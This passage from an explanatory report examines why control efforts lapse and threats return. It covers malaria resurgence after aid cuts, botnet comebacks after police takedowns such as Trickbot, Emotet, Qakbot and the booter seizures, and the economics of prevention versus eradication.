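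The evidence on malaria is the hardest to interpret. allAfrica (2026) reported the WHO's estimate of 282 million cases worldwide in 2024, nine million more than a year earlier, along with the agency's warnings about insecticide and drug resistance. The cuts came later, so they can't explain that rise. National counts since 2024 have moved in different directions.

| Place | Change in malaria | Other influences |
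|---|---|---|
| Southern Africa | Cases rose over the two years to November 2026 | Climate, and a rise that began before most of the cuts |
| Burkina Faso | Cases fell 32% and deaths 44% from 2024 to 2025 | A combined control effort |
| Malawi | Cases fell from 2.4 million in the first half of 2025 to 1.8 million in the first half of 2026 | Net distribution in 2024 and 2025 |

The first row draws on allAfrica's *Southern Africa* (2026), which names climate change and funding cuts as threats, and Arab News' *As climate shifts, malaria gains ground in southern Africa* (2026), which links the surge to the changing climate. The other two rows draw on allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026) and *Malawi Records Sharp Drop in Malaria Cases* (2026).

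Malaria cases can take years to rise after a funding cut. In Malawi, nets delivered in 2024 were still protecting people in 2026. If the country missed its next distribution, the old nets would gradually tear and lose their insecticide, and cases might not rise until a year or two after the money ran out. The declines in Malawi and Burkina Faso show that malaria did not surge everywhere once aid fell, but not how much further it would have fallen with full funding.

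Namibia recorded 122,612 malaria cases and 122 deaths in the first eight months of 2026 (Herriman 2026, *Namibia reports 122,612 confirmed malaria cases*). About 19% of the cases were imported. If cases were steady, the importation formula would give an R of about 0.8. This figure is only a rough guide because Namibia's cases vary with the season and the rains, but it suggests that neighbouring countries' control programmes matter a great deal to Namibia's.

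### Projected deaths

The largest numbers in the debate about aid are projections. In 2025 Cavalcanti and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* that the American cuts could cause about 14 million extra deaths by 2030. They first estimated how strongly USAID funding had been associated with lower death rates across 133 countries, then projected how many more people would die without most of that funding. According to allAfrica, the WHO has warned of two million extra tuberculosis deaths and 10 million extra cases between 2025 and 2035 if donor cuts continue. Gavi expects to save 600,000 fewer lives because of its smaller budget.

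No one has observed these deaths, and the projections depend heavily on how much of the lost money governments and other donors replace. For tuberculosis, their total replacement funding exceeded the loss in the first year. The pandemic forecasts also proved too high, partly because health workers adapted. But one good year is weak evidence against a ten-year projection, especially for diseases whose damage takes time to appear.

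### Why lapses coincide

Control programmes for different diseases often share staff, equipment and supply contracts, which saves money but means that one failure can interrupt several programmes at once. During the pandemic, laboratories used the machines that diagnose tuberculosis to test for COVID-19. In many villages, one health worker gives malaria treatment, refers people with a persistent cough and tells parents when vaccination teams are coming. Before 2025, one large USAID supply contract delivered malaria nets and drugs as well as HIV medicines.

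Suppose three programmes each have about a 10% chance of lapsing in any year. If the causes are unrelated, all three will lapse in the same year about once in a thousand years. Now suppose that half of each programme's risk comes from a shared funder, which has a 5% chance of withdrawing in any year. Each programme is as reliable as before, but all three now lapse together about once in 20 years. A government that looked only at each programme's separate record would greatly underestimate that risk.

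Programmes that lapse together are also harder to restore. When only one falters, a health ministry can usually borrow staff or money from another. In 2020 and 2025, the programmes that might have helped had shortages of their own, as did neighbouring countries.

### Losing surveillance in the same shock

Surveillance uses the same staff, laboratories and donors as control, so it tends to weaken at the same time. In early 2025 the WHO asked 108 of its country offices about the effects of the aid cuts, and more than half reported disruption to disease surveillance. The United States had also been paying about $8 million a year for the central work of a network of more than 700 laboratories that confirm measles cases. Gavi says its funding shortage has already reduced its ability to monitor outbreaks.

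The clearest measured loss is in vaccination surveys. Survey teams visit homes and check children's vaccination cards, which exposes errors in the figures that clinics report. UNICEF received only 18 national surveys for its 2026 estimates, down from 50 in 2024 and an average of 33 a year between 2015 and 2019. In early 2025 USAID stopped one of the main international survey programmes, which it had funded for decades, and this probably explains part of the drop. The evidence that vaccination coverage improved in 2025 is therefore weaker than the evidence for earlier changes.

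If true cases rise by 20% while the share that clinics detect falls from 60% to 50%, the number of reported cases doesn't change. Officials could take the steady count as proof that the cut had done no harm. They can guard against this by tracking how many people clinics test and what share of the tests are positive. If testing falls by half and the positive share doubles, it is more likely that clinics are missing cases than that the disease is stable, although the positive share also rises when clinics test only their sickest patients.

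## How botnets come back after takedowns

Unlike diseases and insects, botnets have operators who can see what they lost in a takedown and start replacing it, often from countries where the police pursuing them can't make arrests. Trickbot, Emotet and Qakbot all came back after large international operations, with gaps ranging from a few days to ten months.

### The parts of a botnet

The malware on an infected computer holds a list of internet addresses for its command servers and tries them until one responds. The operators can then use that server to instruct the malware to steal passwords, send spam or install more programs. The operators of the largest botnets earned much of their money by selling other gangs access to infected computers. Those gangs installed ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

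Defenders have three main methods, and none of them removes every part of the botnet.

| Part | After a server seizure | After a forced uninstall | After an arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected machines | Still infected, but cut off | Clean, if they were online | Still infected |
| Command servers | Gone until operators replace them | Already under police control | Still running if other members are free |
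| Malware code | Operators have copies | Operators have copies | Other members have copies |
| Operators | Free | Free | Fewer |
| Partner gangs | Free | Free, with their own malware still on the machines | Mostly free |

A seizure stops a botnet at once because the infected machines can no longer receive commands. But the machines keep trying to connect to a list of addresses, and an operator who regains one of those addresses regains control of them. Defenders can prevent this by redirecting the connections to their own server, known as a sinkhole. They must keep it running for as long as machines stay infected, which for the Conficker worm meant many years.

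In a forced uninstall, police use the seized servers to order every infected machine that connects to delete the botnet's malware. Any other malware stays on the machine, and the user may still be fooled by another malicious attachment.

### Trickbot in October 2020

Trickbot appeared in 2016 as a program for stealing bank details. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at the security company Check Point describe it as the successor to Dyre, whose operators the Russian authorities had arrested. The two programs shared a lot of code, so Dyre's line of malware continued after the arrests ended its botnet. By 2020 only Emotet was larger, and criminals were using both to deliver Ryuk ransomware.

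Several groups attacked the Trickbot botnet shortly before the US presidential election. US Cyber Command reportedly sent infected machines a file that replaced the command server's address with the machine's own, so that each machine tried to connect to itself instead of the server. According to SecurityWeek, the early efforts isolated only a fairly small share of the infected machines.

Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020) reports that the company and its partners disabled 62 of the 69 core Trickbot servers they had first identified. When the operators tried to add 59 more, Microsoft and its partners disabled 58 of them. By 18 October, 120 of the 128 known servers (94%) were down. The seven still running from the original list were hacked household devices such as routers, which internet providers had to clean without cutting off their customers.

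Microsoft's disruption of Trickbot worked for a time. iTnews' *Microsoft's anti-Trickbot ransomware disruption holding up* describes a fresh copy of Trickbot with 16 server addresses, none of which responded. Microsoft once found new servers, completed the legal process and disabled them in under three hours.

The 94% figure covers only servers, however. The takedown left the operators and their code untouched, and Microsoft saw the operators trying to deliver their malware through a competing gang. On 28 October, ten days after Microsoft's count, US agencies warned hospitals of an imminent wave of ransomware from criminals using Trickbot and a newer program, BazarLoader.

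Ladutska and colleagues counted more than 140,000 Trickbot victims in 149 countries over roughly the next 11 months. Trickbot topped Check Point's ranking of the most common malware in May, June and September 2021. Check Point gives no comparable count from before the takedown, so its figures show that Trickbot survived but not whether it regained its old size.

### How Trickbot rebuilt Emotet

Emotet had infected more than 1.5 million machines by January 2021, when police seized its servers. On 25 April they used those servers to uninstall it. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) describes this as effectively removing the entire botnet.

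In mid-November, machines infected with Trickbot began installing a new version of Emotet. The police had not been able to remove Trickbot through Emotet's servers, so Emotet's operators could restart on computers that a partner already controlled.

Cryptolaemus, a group of volunteers who track Emotet, told The Record in the first days of the comeback that the new botnet didn't seem very large and wasn't yet sending spam. Ladutska and colleagues later estimated that its activity was at least half its January 2021 level and still rising in December. The two accounts are compatible if Emotet grew quickly in its first weeks.

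Reseeding lets a botnet skip its slowest stage of growth. If a gang starts with 100 infected machines and spam doubles the number every month, it needs ten months to reach 100,000. A partner that already controls 100,000 machines can provide them in days, and the gang can then grow faster by sending spam from all of them.

The gang that ran Trickbot probably also had a motive to help rebuild Emotet. Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken* cites researchers at the security firm AdvIntel, who found that the operators of the Conti ransomware had pushed for Emotet's return because it had supplied them with victims. IBM's *Trickbot rising* attributes Conti to the Trickbot gang.

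Thirteen months earlier, Emotet had been the one spreading Trickbot. It was still running while Microsoft attacked Trickbot, and it delivered the copy of Trickbot with 16 dead addresses. Each botnet could reintroduce the other. Disabling both at the same time would have removed this route of reinfection, but the two operations were three months apart.

### Qakbot in August 2023

The Qakbot botnet had been running for about 15 years when the FBI and its partners announced on 29 August 2023 that they had taken it over. They found more than 700,000 infected computers, redirected their traffic to FBI servers and sent them a program to uninstall the malware. They also seized about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency, but announced no arrests.

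In October, researchers at Cisco linked Qakbot's operators to an email campaign that had started before the takedown and continued after it, delivering other gangs' malware. They concluded that the takedown had probably missed the equipment the gang used to send spam. In December, less than four months after the takedown, Microsoft found a new version of Qakbot in emails sent to hotel businesses by someone posing as the US Internal Revenue Service.

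This comeback was small, and there is no good public evidence that Qakbot approached its old size again. Many of its former customers had switched to other malware, including a newer program called Pikabot. *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware* (Riehle, 2025) reports that Qakbot was still active enough for police to target it a second time in May 2025.

That month US prosecutors charged a Russian man, Rustam Gallyamov, with leading the gang. They said that after losing the botnet, it switched to flooding employees' inboxes with unwanted email and then tricking the employees into giving it access to their company's network. Counts of infected machines would not include these attacks, so Qakbot's decline overstates how far its operators' crimes fell.

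### What reduced each botnet

Trickbot's operators shut it down themselves in late February 2022. The Record's *TrickBot gang shuts down botnet after months of inactivity* reports that they had set up no new servers and sent no spam since mid-December. Security products had become so good at detecting Trickbot that the gang struggled to infect machines and sell access to them. The security company Sophos dates the end to 1 March and describes months of internal debate about the botnet's declining effectiveness.

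The dates rule out several other explanations for the shutdown. Someone began publishing Conti's internal messages on 27 February, and a similar leak about Trickbot followed in March, but the botnet had been idle for more than two months by then. The United States and Britain first sanctioned members of the gang in February 2023, a year after the shutdown. Arrests came earlier, but IBM reports that the gang recovered from the arrest of a developer in February 2021, and Trickbot topped Check Point's ranking three months later.

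After giving up Trickbot, its operators probably moved to other platforms, such as Emotet, or joined another criminal group, according to CyberScoop's *TrickBot malware suddenly got quiet, researchers say*. Sophos says they could rebuild Trickbot at any time.

Emotet's decline fits better with changes Microsoft made to Office. Emotet's emails usually carried a document containing a macro, a small program that runs inside Word or Excel, and tried to persuade the reader to switch it on. In January 2022, Microsoft disabled an old type of Excel macro by default. In July, after testing, it began the general rollout of a wider change that blocked macros in files from the internet.

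Emotet's operators first tried to work around the restrictions on macros. Trend Micro found many new infections in the first quarter of 2022, a large share of them in Japan. Some emails used the old Excel macros, which still ran where organisations had not adopted the new default. Others used link files, which need no macro. Emotet stopped sending spam from mid-July until early November, returned briefly, and reappeared in March 2023 with infected OneNote files. It has been largely inactive since.

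No seizure or arrest explains that decline, so the macro block is a plausible cause. But Conti, Emotet's most important customer, broke up in May 2022, only weeks before the July pause. The evidence isn't good enough to separate their effects.

Qakbot's operators faced the same block, so their case helps show how important macros were. The security company Proofpoint found that criminals' use of macro attachments fell by about two-thirds between October 2021 and June 2022, while their use of other file types rose sharply. Qakbot's operators made this switch and still had over 700,000 infected machines in August 2023. The block closed an easy route into many computers and keeps working without further campaigns, but a capable gang could find another way in.

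The takedown is the most likely cause of Qakbot's decline. Emotet recovered much further, even though police had removed both its servers and its malware too. Qakbot may have recovered less because fewer other botnets could reinstall it. By August 2023, Trickbot was closed and Emotet was silent. Three cases are too few to test this explanation.

### How long the effects last

The best measurements come from a simpler criminal business, booters, which are websites that knock other people's computers offline for a fee, usually by flooding them with traffic. This flood is called a denial-of-service attack, or a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack when it comes from many machines. A month's use of a booter costs about $10 to $20, and many customers are young people who want to disrupt an opponent in an online game.

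Many booters bounce their traffic off badly configured servers, so researchers set up decoy servers and record each attempt to use them. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues) used five years of these records to estimate the expected number of attacks each week, based on trend and season, and then looked for drops after police action. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) did the same for later seizures and added data from a network security company and the booters' own attack counts.

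The last column multiplies the size of each drop by its length, to give the number of normal weeks' attacks that it prevented.

| Action | Drop in attacks | Duration | Normal weeks' attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Police seize Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| FBI seizes 15 domains, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |
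| Police seize 48 booters, December 2022 | 20–40% | About 6 weeks | 1.2–2.4 |
| Police seize 11 booters, May 2023 | No clear drop | – | About 0 |

Closing one section of HackForums, a large hacking forum where booters advertised, reduced attacks at least as much as any of the seizures, probably because customers had more trouble finding a working service. When Webstresser, the largest booter of its time, was seized, other sites absorbed its customers within weeks. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled after that seizure, and Collier and colleagues attribute the increase to revenge on the Dutch police who had led the operation. Publicised court cases had no consistent effect on attacks.

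These durations are approximate. The booter researchers put the recovery from the December 2018 seizures at about six weeks, not ten, in *Evidence based policing (of booters)*, a post on the Cambridge security research blog Light Blue Touchpaper. Attacks often dip around Christmas anyway, so Vu and colleagues treat their estimate for December 2022 as an upper limit.

In the 2022 operation, the most closely observed takedown of its kind, 23 of the 48 seized booters never returned. The other 25 came back under new addresses, half of them within 19 hours, but their visits stayed 80–90% below their earlier level. Yet the number of attacks worldwide recovered in about six weeks. The two largest booters, which reported more than half of all attacks, had escaped the seizures, and new small sites replaced much of what the others had lost.

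All 11 booters seized in May 2023 came back, half of them within 42 hours. Nine had already survived the first round, so these were the most determined operators and not a typical sample. Their median time from registering a new address to getting the site running had fallen from eight hours to two.

Search advertisements had a longer effect and cost a few thousand pounds. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought advertisements warning people who searched for booters that DDoS attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing while attacks on American ones kept rising. Growth resumed a few months after the advertisements ended. Collier and colleagues think the campaign mainly put off new customers, so it probably had to keep running to reach each new group of teenagers.

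### Operation Endgame

Since 2024, police in Europe and North America have attacked many botnets and related services at once, in repeated rounds called Operation Endgame. Fortune (2024) gives the figures for the first round, and Riehle gives those for the second. Hackread's *Operation Endgame Disrupts SocGholish Malware Infrastructure* gives the server count for November 2025. The 2026 figures come from Witts's *Europol, Microsoft, And Industry Partners Recover 27 Million Stolen Credentials* (2026) and Otto's *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (2026).

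| Round | Some of the targets | Servers | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Trickbot, Bumblebee, Pikabot, SmokeLoader | Over 100 | Over 2,000 domains, 4 arrests |
| May 2025 | Trickbot, Bumblebee, Qakbot, DanaBot | About 300 | 650 domains, 20 arrest warrants |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | Over 1,025 | – |
| June 2026 | StealC, Amadey, SocGholish | Over 300 | 27 million stolen credentials, €41 million frozen |
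| November 2026 | StealC, CastleRAT, Gootloader | 235 | 257 domains, credentials of 6.4 million victims |

Attacking several services at once addresses the weakness that Emotet exposed, because a gang that loses its botnet can't easily rent another if police have seized the alternatives in the same week. This should slow recovery, but the published totals count what police seized and don't show how many infections or ransomware attacks the seizures prevented. The number of servers taken down may reveal little about that, as Trickbot's 94% suggests.

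Police targeted Trickbot and Bumblebee in each of the first two rounds, although Trickbot's operators had closed their botnet in 2022. According to SecuringIndustry's *Operation ENDGAME cracks down on ransomware*, the 2025 round targeted new variants and successor groups that emerged after the 2024 takedowns. In November 2026, investigators dismantled 102 servers belonging to StealC, a password-stealing program, five months after first seizing its servers. The operators may have rebuilt, or the June round may have missed some machines.

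Police have also cleaned websites that spread malware. Palmer (2026), in *Operation Endgame Disrupts Network Linked to Major Ransomware Gang*, reports that the June round removed SocGholish from 15,000 sites. In November, police cleaned another 681 sites that Gootloader had used to offer fake legal documents. Criminals can hack a cleaned site again if its owner keeps using a stolen password, so the authorities told owners to change their login details and install updates.

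The operation's most lasting product may be the information police seized, because operators can replace a server in hours but cannot take back a customer list. ITPro's *Seized database helps Europol snare botnet customers in ‘Operation Endgame’ follow-up sting* describes how a database from the 2024 round led police to people who had paid to install malware through SmokeLoader, several of whom were detained the following year. In January 2026 Dutch police also arrested a man they suspect of running a service that let malware writers test their programs against security products. Detection had done much to end Trickbot, so making such tests harder could shorten the useful life of its successors.

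### Did defenders turn elsewhere?

These returns began too soon after the takedowns for defenders' loss of interest to explain much. Trickbot's operators tried to bring 59 new servers online while Microsoft's team was hunting for them, and many booters came back within a day.

Police and researchers also kept watching Emotet after the seizure. Police uninstalled the malware three months later, and researchers spotted the new version within days of its release in November. But they could not stop its operators from trying again. In 2024, the police behind Operation Endgame were still asking the public for help identifying the person they believed had run Emotet.

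Police waited four years between the first two large booter seizures, but less than five months before the third. If lost attention were the main problem, the quicker follow-up should have prolonged the effect, yet attacks did not clearly fall. The comparison isn't fair, because the third operation hit far fewer sites and most of them had already proved hard to remove. Still, it suggests that more frequent takedowns are not enough when the operators remain free and customers still want the service.

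Declining attention from defenders may have mattered more to how far Trickbot recovered. Microsoft planned its campaign around the election on 3 November 2020 and promised to keep seeking court orders until then. No public operation of similar intensity followed in 2021, when Trickbot again became the most common malware in Check Point's ranking. Ladutska and colleagues write that "taking down a botnet is easier than maintaining a botnet in de-activated state". Continued seizures might have kept Trickbot small, but lawyers, investigators and hosting companies would have had to respond within hours for as long as the gang kept trying to rebuild it.

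### The case for buying time

A temporary takedown can be worthwhile if the protected period matters more than usual. Microsoft said it aimed to disrupt Trickbot during the most intense part of the election, and judged that the operators were spending their time on new servers instead of new attacks. Police often seize booters in December because attacks usually increase during the school holidays.

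Delaying a botnet's return can also be valuable in ordinary months. Check Point estimates that Emotet caused about $2.5 billion in damage since 2014, or roughly $360 million a year up to the seizure. At that rate, ten months without Emotet would have prevented about $300 million in damage, probably far more than the operation cost. The true saving must have been smaller, because ransomware gangs could buy access from Trickbot and others in the meantime, but even a tenth of that amount would be $30 million.

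The booter figures are less encouraging. If every operation cut attacks by 30% for six weeks, police would need almost nine a year to hold attacks at that lower level, and the May 2023 round gives little reason to expect later ones to work as well as the first. Vu and colleagues defend repeated takedowns on other grounds, arguing that each one drives out some of the less committed operators, makes the survivors harder to find and weakens the belief that the business is safe. They found that claims that booters were legal had become much rarer on hacking forums than five years before.

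Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025) argues that police should aim to keep the booter market from ever feeling stable, and that leaving only committed criminals as customers would count as success. The number of attacks would then be a poor short-run measure of progress, since a few skilled customers can launch a great many. But if attacks keep returning to their old level within weeks, victims have gained little so far.

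## Why control efforts lapse after they succeed

Botnets came back mainly because their operators rebuilt them. Malaria has no operator, so when it returns, the usual cause is a change in either the control programme or local conditions. The 2012 review by Cohen and colleagues is the broadest attempt to determine which of the two was responsible.

### The causes of 75 malaria resurgences

Cohen and colleagues screened 927 publications and found 75 resurgences in 61 countries between the 1930s and the 2000s. They recorded every suggested cause for each resurgence, so the same resurgence can fall into several categories.

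| Suggested cause | Resurgences | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened control programme | 68 | 91% |
| Greater potential for transmission, for example through migration or irrigation | 44 | 59% |
| Technical problems, mainly resistance to insecticides or drugs | 24 | 32% |

Lack of money was the most common reason control programmes weakened. It was a factor in 39 of 68 cases according to the review's abstract, and in 37 according to its main text. Complacency or poor execution was a factor in 32 cases, war or disaster in 17, and a deliberate decision to stop in 17.

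Only 45 of the 273 suggested causes (16%) came with a detailed analysis. Weakened programmes were still the most common cause among those 45, with 27, followed by transmission potential with 15 and technical problems with 3. Cohen and colleagues suspect that people who worked for national programmes were less likely to blame those programmes.

The review covers only places where malaria came back. It leaves out programmes that lost funding and still kept malaria down, so the 91% is not the chance that a cut leads to a resurgence. The review's data are consistent with 68 resurgences among 80 weakened programmes, which would make resurgence the usual result, or among 800, which would make it uncommon.

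### Money withdrawn after success

In several countries, donors or governments cut a malaria programme because it had worked.

| Place | Result of control | Cut | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 1.7% of blood tests positive in 1969 | Foreign aid phased out in 1970 | 8.0% positive within six years |
| Swaziland | Malaria no longer seen as a public health problem in the 1950s | Staff reduced from 36 to 7 by the end of the 1960s | Epidemics with thousands of cases |
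| Monrovia, Liberia | Hospital admissions down about 95% from 1945 to 1947 | Budget reduced by 80% in 1948 | No remaining effect on transmission by 1950 |

Monrovia fits the pattern less well than the other two, because officials cut that programme for being too expensive. Success may have made the cost harder to justify, but the review contains no evidence of that. Donors also withdraw when they think a programme has failed. A US-funded project in Zanzibar closed for that reason with about $1 million unspent, and on the island of Pemba the malaria rate rose from 23% in 1989 to over 60% in 1994.

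Control efforts sometimes weaken even when funding continues. After Mauritius was certified malaria-free, it stopped regular testing and scaled back mosquito control, and malaria returned after a natural disaster. Cohen and colleagues think that an "out of sight, out of mind" problem causes most financial and operational lapses. They describe cases where this happened but did not count how often it did. Other lapses had different causes. Many of the programmes that were deliberately stopped were pilot projects that were always due to end, and wars interrupt programmes whether or not they are working.

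### Falling demand for protection

People have less reason to protect themselves against a disease that has become rare. In *Economic Epidemiology and Infectious Diseases*, Philipson (1999) adds this behaviour to a standard epidemic model, building on earlier work with Geoffard. People in the model buy a vaccine only when the risk of infection justifies the price. As the disease becomes rare, they stop buying it, unprotected newborns accumulate and the disease returns. A private market therefore can't eradicate the disease while the vaccine costs anything.

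The same response weakens public programmes. Suppose a vaccine mandate covers 60% of children and half of the others get the vaccine voluntarily, for total coverage of 80%. Extending the mandate to 70% would raise the total to 85% if half of the remaining children still got the vaccine. But if the disease becomes rarer and only 35% of them do, the total reaches only 80.5%.

Bauch and Earn (2004), in *Vaccination and the theory of games*, treat vaccination as a game in which each parent's best choice depends on what other parents do. Suppose parents believe that a vaccine seriously harms one child in 100,000, while the disease seriously harms one infected child in 1,000. Parents who think only of their own child will want the vaccine if the chance of infection is above 1%. When nearly everyone else is immune, the chance is below 1%. A scare that makes the vaccine seem ten times as dangerous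 raises the cut-off to 10%. Bauch and Earn find that scares reduce vaccination most for highly contagious diseases such as measles, and that coverage is hard to restore even after the fear has largely passed.

Parents respond to outbreaks by vaccinating more, but often only slightly. Oster found in *Does Disease Cause Vaccination?* that a large whooping cough outbreak in an American county could reduce the share of unvaccinated children starting school the next year by 28%, which was only 1.2 percentage points because few children were unvaccinated to begin with. *Sociodemographic inequalities in the epidemiology and vaccine uptake within a large outbreak* reports that first-dose coverage rose by 1.1 points during a measles outbreak in Birmingham, England, in 2023–24, compared with 0.6 points in a period without an outbreak. A catch-up campaign was running during the outbreak, so fear of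 measles may explain only part of the difference.

Philipson reports a stronger effect in American data from 1984 to 1991, when local measles cases influenced the timing of a child's first dose more than any other factor studied. But outbreaks also bring news coverage and public campaigns, and Philipson acknowledges that such studies do not show why demand rises. Oster found that parents' responses did not match changes in future risk and suggests that they react to hearing about cases. This reaction is simpler than the calculation in the models, but it would also lower demand after a successful programme, when parents hear about few cases.

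### Why prevention loses budget contests

Officials can count a programme's spending and the cases that still occur, but they have to estimate the cases it prevents. A malaria programme that spends $10 million a year to keep cases at 100 instead of 100,000 pays about $100 for each case prevented. Dividing its budget by the 100 remaining cases gives $100,000 per case, and that figure rises as the programme prevents more cases.

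*The economics of malaria control and elimination*, a review of economic studies, estimated that finishing polio eradication would cost about $0.5 billion a year. Only 27 cases were diagnosed that year, so this came to $18 million per case averted. That figure leaves out the cases that would occur if polio spread again. The review also estimated that the whole eradication campaign would save at least $40–50 billion by 2035.

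Voters may make the problem worse. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Healy and Malhotra compared American presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending in each county. The president's party gained votes from relief after a disaster but none, on average, from preparedness spending, although each dollar spent on preparedness saved about $15 in future damage. Voters can't observe how bad a flood would have been without the spending, and the benefit may arrive under a different president.

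Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, present evidence that voters do want prevention. In their survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% would put prevention ahead of relief and 20% would do the reverse. Prevention still had more support than relief after people had read arguments for relief. Gilens and colleagues think voters may fail to reward prevention because they rarely hear about it. People can favour prevention in a survey without having to pay for it, but prevention measures on real ballots passed as often as other measures did, which makes the explanation more credible. If it is right, health departments could protect their budgets by publishing good estimates of what they have prevented. Neither the survey nor the ballot comparison tested this on a long-running disease programme.

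### Short grants for a permanent need

Aid donors usually promise money for a few years, but places that suit malaria need control for decades. In the highlands of western Kenya, three rounds of spraying with WHO support cut the share of people infected to between 0.5% and 2%. The local government took over the cost in 1957, but it equalled the district's entire health budget, so spraying stopped. By 1959, malaria had risen strikingly. India likewise ran short of DDT after American aid ended.

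*Relegating malaria resurgences to history* (Newman, 2012) describes the same weakness in more recent funding. International commitments for malaria grew from under $100 million in 2003 to more than $2 billion in 2011, and then the Global Fund cancelled a round of grants. The fund had emergency rules to keep some services running after a grant ended, but these covered HIV and tuberculosis drugs, not malaria prevention. This may be because a clinic can name the patients who will lose their drugs, but nobody knows who will catch malaria when old bed nets wear out.

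Many governments could pay for more of their malaria control themselves. Newman reports that 1% of domestic spending would buy a net for every person at risk in 75 of the 99 countries with malaria, though nets are only part of a control programme.

### Eradication compared with permanent control

Eradication removes the need for permanent funding. Barrett, in *Eradication versus control*, calls the money countries save by no longer vaccinating a "dividend". To compare this dividend with the cost of a campaign, economists reduce the value of future savings by a fixed rate each year. At 3%, saving $100 million every year forever is worth $100 million ÷ 0.03, or about $3.3 billion today. A government spending $100 million a year on control could justify paying up to $3.3 billion for certain eradication, or about $830 million for a one-in-four chance.

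Barrett puts the extra cost of eradicating smallpox at about $100 million and the benefit at $1.35 billion a year, a return of roughly 450 to 1. The United States alone saved $150 million a year, so it would have gained even if it had paid the whole international bill itself. The campaign still struggled to raise money. Barrett suggests that countries hoped others would pay, and that the gains were spread so widely within each country that no group lobbied hard for them.

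Barrett and Hoel (2007) conclude in *Optimal Disease Eradication* that, if eradication is feasible, the best policy is either a low vaccination rate or eradication, and never a high rate maintained forever. A country that vaccinates nearly everyone pays most of the cost of eradication every year without getting the savings that come from being able to stop.

The result depends on eradication being feasible, which planners may learn only by trying. Barrett expected polio cases to reach zero by about 2005, but the virus was still spreading in three countries more than a decade later. The last cases can also be very expensive to find. *The economics of malaria control and elimination* cites evidence that eliminating malaria costs at least as much as controlling it, and a country that eliminates it alone does not get the full dividend.

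Eliminating a disease can cost less than continuing to control it, as with river blindness, which blackflies spread. *Financial and Economic Costs of the Elimination and Eradication of Onchocerciasis* estimates costs in Africa from 2013 to 2045 at $4.3 billion for control, $2.9 billion for elimination and $2.7 billion for eradication. Most of the saving comes from stopping mass treatment in places that have eliminated the disease. The further saving from eradication is so small that it could be zero.

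Barrett's comparison also assumes that governments will maintain whatever level of control they choose. If the $100 million programme has a 3% chance each year of a lapse that causes $1 billion in damage, the expected damage adds $30 million a year to the cost of control. This raises the amount worth paying for guaranteed eradication from $3.3 billion to $4.3 billion.

### The chance of a lapse over decades

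A small yearly risk of a lapse adds up to a large risk over a long period. If a programme has a 3% chance of a serious lapse each year and the years are independent, its chance of avoiding one for 25 years is 0.97²⁵, or about 47%, which leaves about a 53% chance of at least one.

| Yearly chance of a serious lapse | Over 10 years | Over 25 years | Over 50 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
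| 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 22% | 39% | 63% |
| 3% | 26% | 53% | 78% | 95% |

The 3% is only an illustration. There were four resurgences among 50 countries that had eliminated malaria, which is roughly 0.2% a year over about 40 years. The risk of a lapse must have been higher, since many of these countries could relax control without malaria returning.

Programmes also differ in their risk of lapsing. If half have a yearly risk of 0.5% and the other half 5.5%, the average is still 3%, but only 44% of them will lapse within 25 years. Nearly four-fifths of those that last will be from the lower-risk half. A long record is therefore some evidence that a programme is well protected, provided its circumstances have not changed.

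A shared funder makes countries' control efforts lapse at the same time but in fewer years, which gives a threat fewer chances to return. If ten countries each have a 3% yearly risk of a lapse and those risks are unrelated, at least one country will lapse in 26% of years. If all ten lapse only when the same donor withdraws, that figure falls to 3%.

Repairing lapses quickly can matter as much as avoiding them. Suppose each round of infection takes a month, and each case causes an average of 1.5 new cases during a lapse and 0.9 once control is restored. Three months without control multiply cases by 3.4, and the restored programme needs about a year to undo the increase. A year without control multiplies cases by 130, and recovery takes nearly four years. If the yearly risk of a lapse is 3% and managers repair nine lapses in ten within three months, the yearly risk of a longer lapse is 0.3%,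 and the chance of one within 25 years falls from 53% to about 7%.

Restoring control after a lapse is often slow. Madagascar had nearly cleared malaria from its highlands by 1960 and had closed even its treatment centres by 1979. Malaria returned, and renewed DDT spraying eventually brought it back under control. Cohen and colleagues date the end of the resurgence to 1988. Restoring control quickly requires people who are still looking for cases, and staff and supplies they can call on.

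### Control that has lasted for generations

Some societies have maintained protection for much longer than any malaria programme. Regional water boards have looked after Dutch dikes since the Middle Ages. They collect their own taxes, and national law sets the level of protection the dikes must provide. Cities began to chlorinate drinking water routinely in the early twentieth century, and many water companies have done so ever since. Customers pay for it through their bills, and many countries require disinfection by law.

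A few programmes may have lasted a long time through luck. If each had a 3% risk of a serious lapse every year, 22% would still reach 50 years without one. But luck is a poor explanation for why chlorination has lasted, because thousands of separate suppliers have kept it going through wars, recessions and changes of government.

Earmarked money probably helps sustain control efforts, since a water board, for example, does not have to compete with schools and hospitals for its income each year. But governments can abolish an earmark, as the US federal government did when it merged its tuberculosis grants into general ones before New York's epidemic. Earmarks are also not essential, since many countries pay for childhood vaccination from general health budgets and have kept coverage high for decades.

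A legal duty works only if someone checks that people carry it out. In Walkerton, Ontario, operators used too little chlorine and falsified their records. Contaminated water killed seven people there in 2000 and made about 2,300 ill. School vaccination laws also weaken when states grant exemptions freely.

Routine delivery may be the most useful feature to copy. Chlorine comes in water that people want anyway, so suppliers have to keep their staff and equipment working even when nobody is thinking about typhoid. Cohen and colleagues similarly recommend that governments plan and fund regular malaria control activities, as they do childhood vaccination, however few cases there are. The return of measles shows that routine delivery does not guarantee success, but the United States kept measles eliminated for a quarter of a century.

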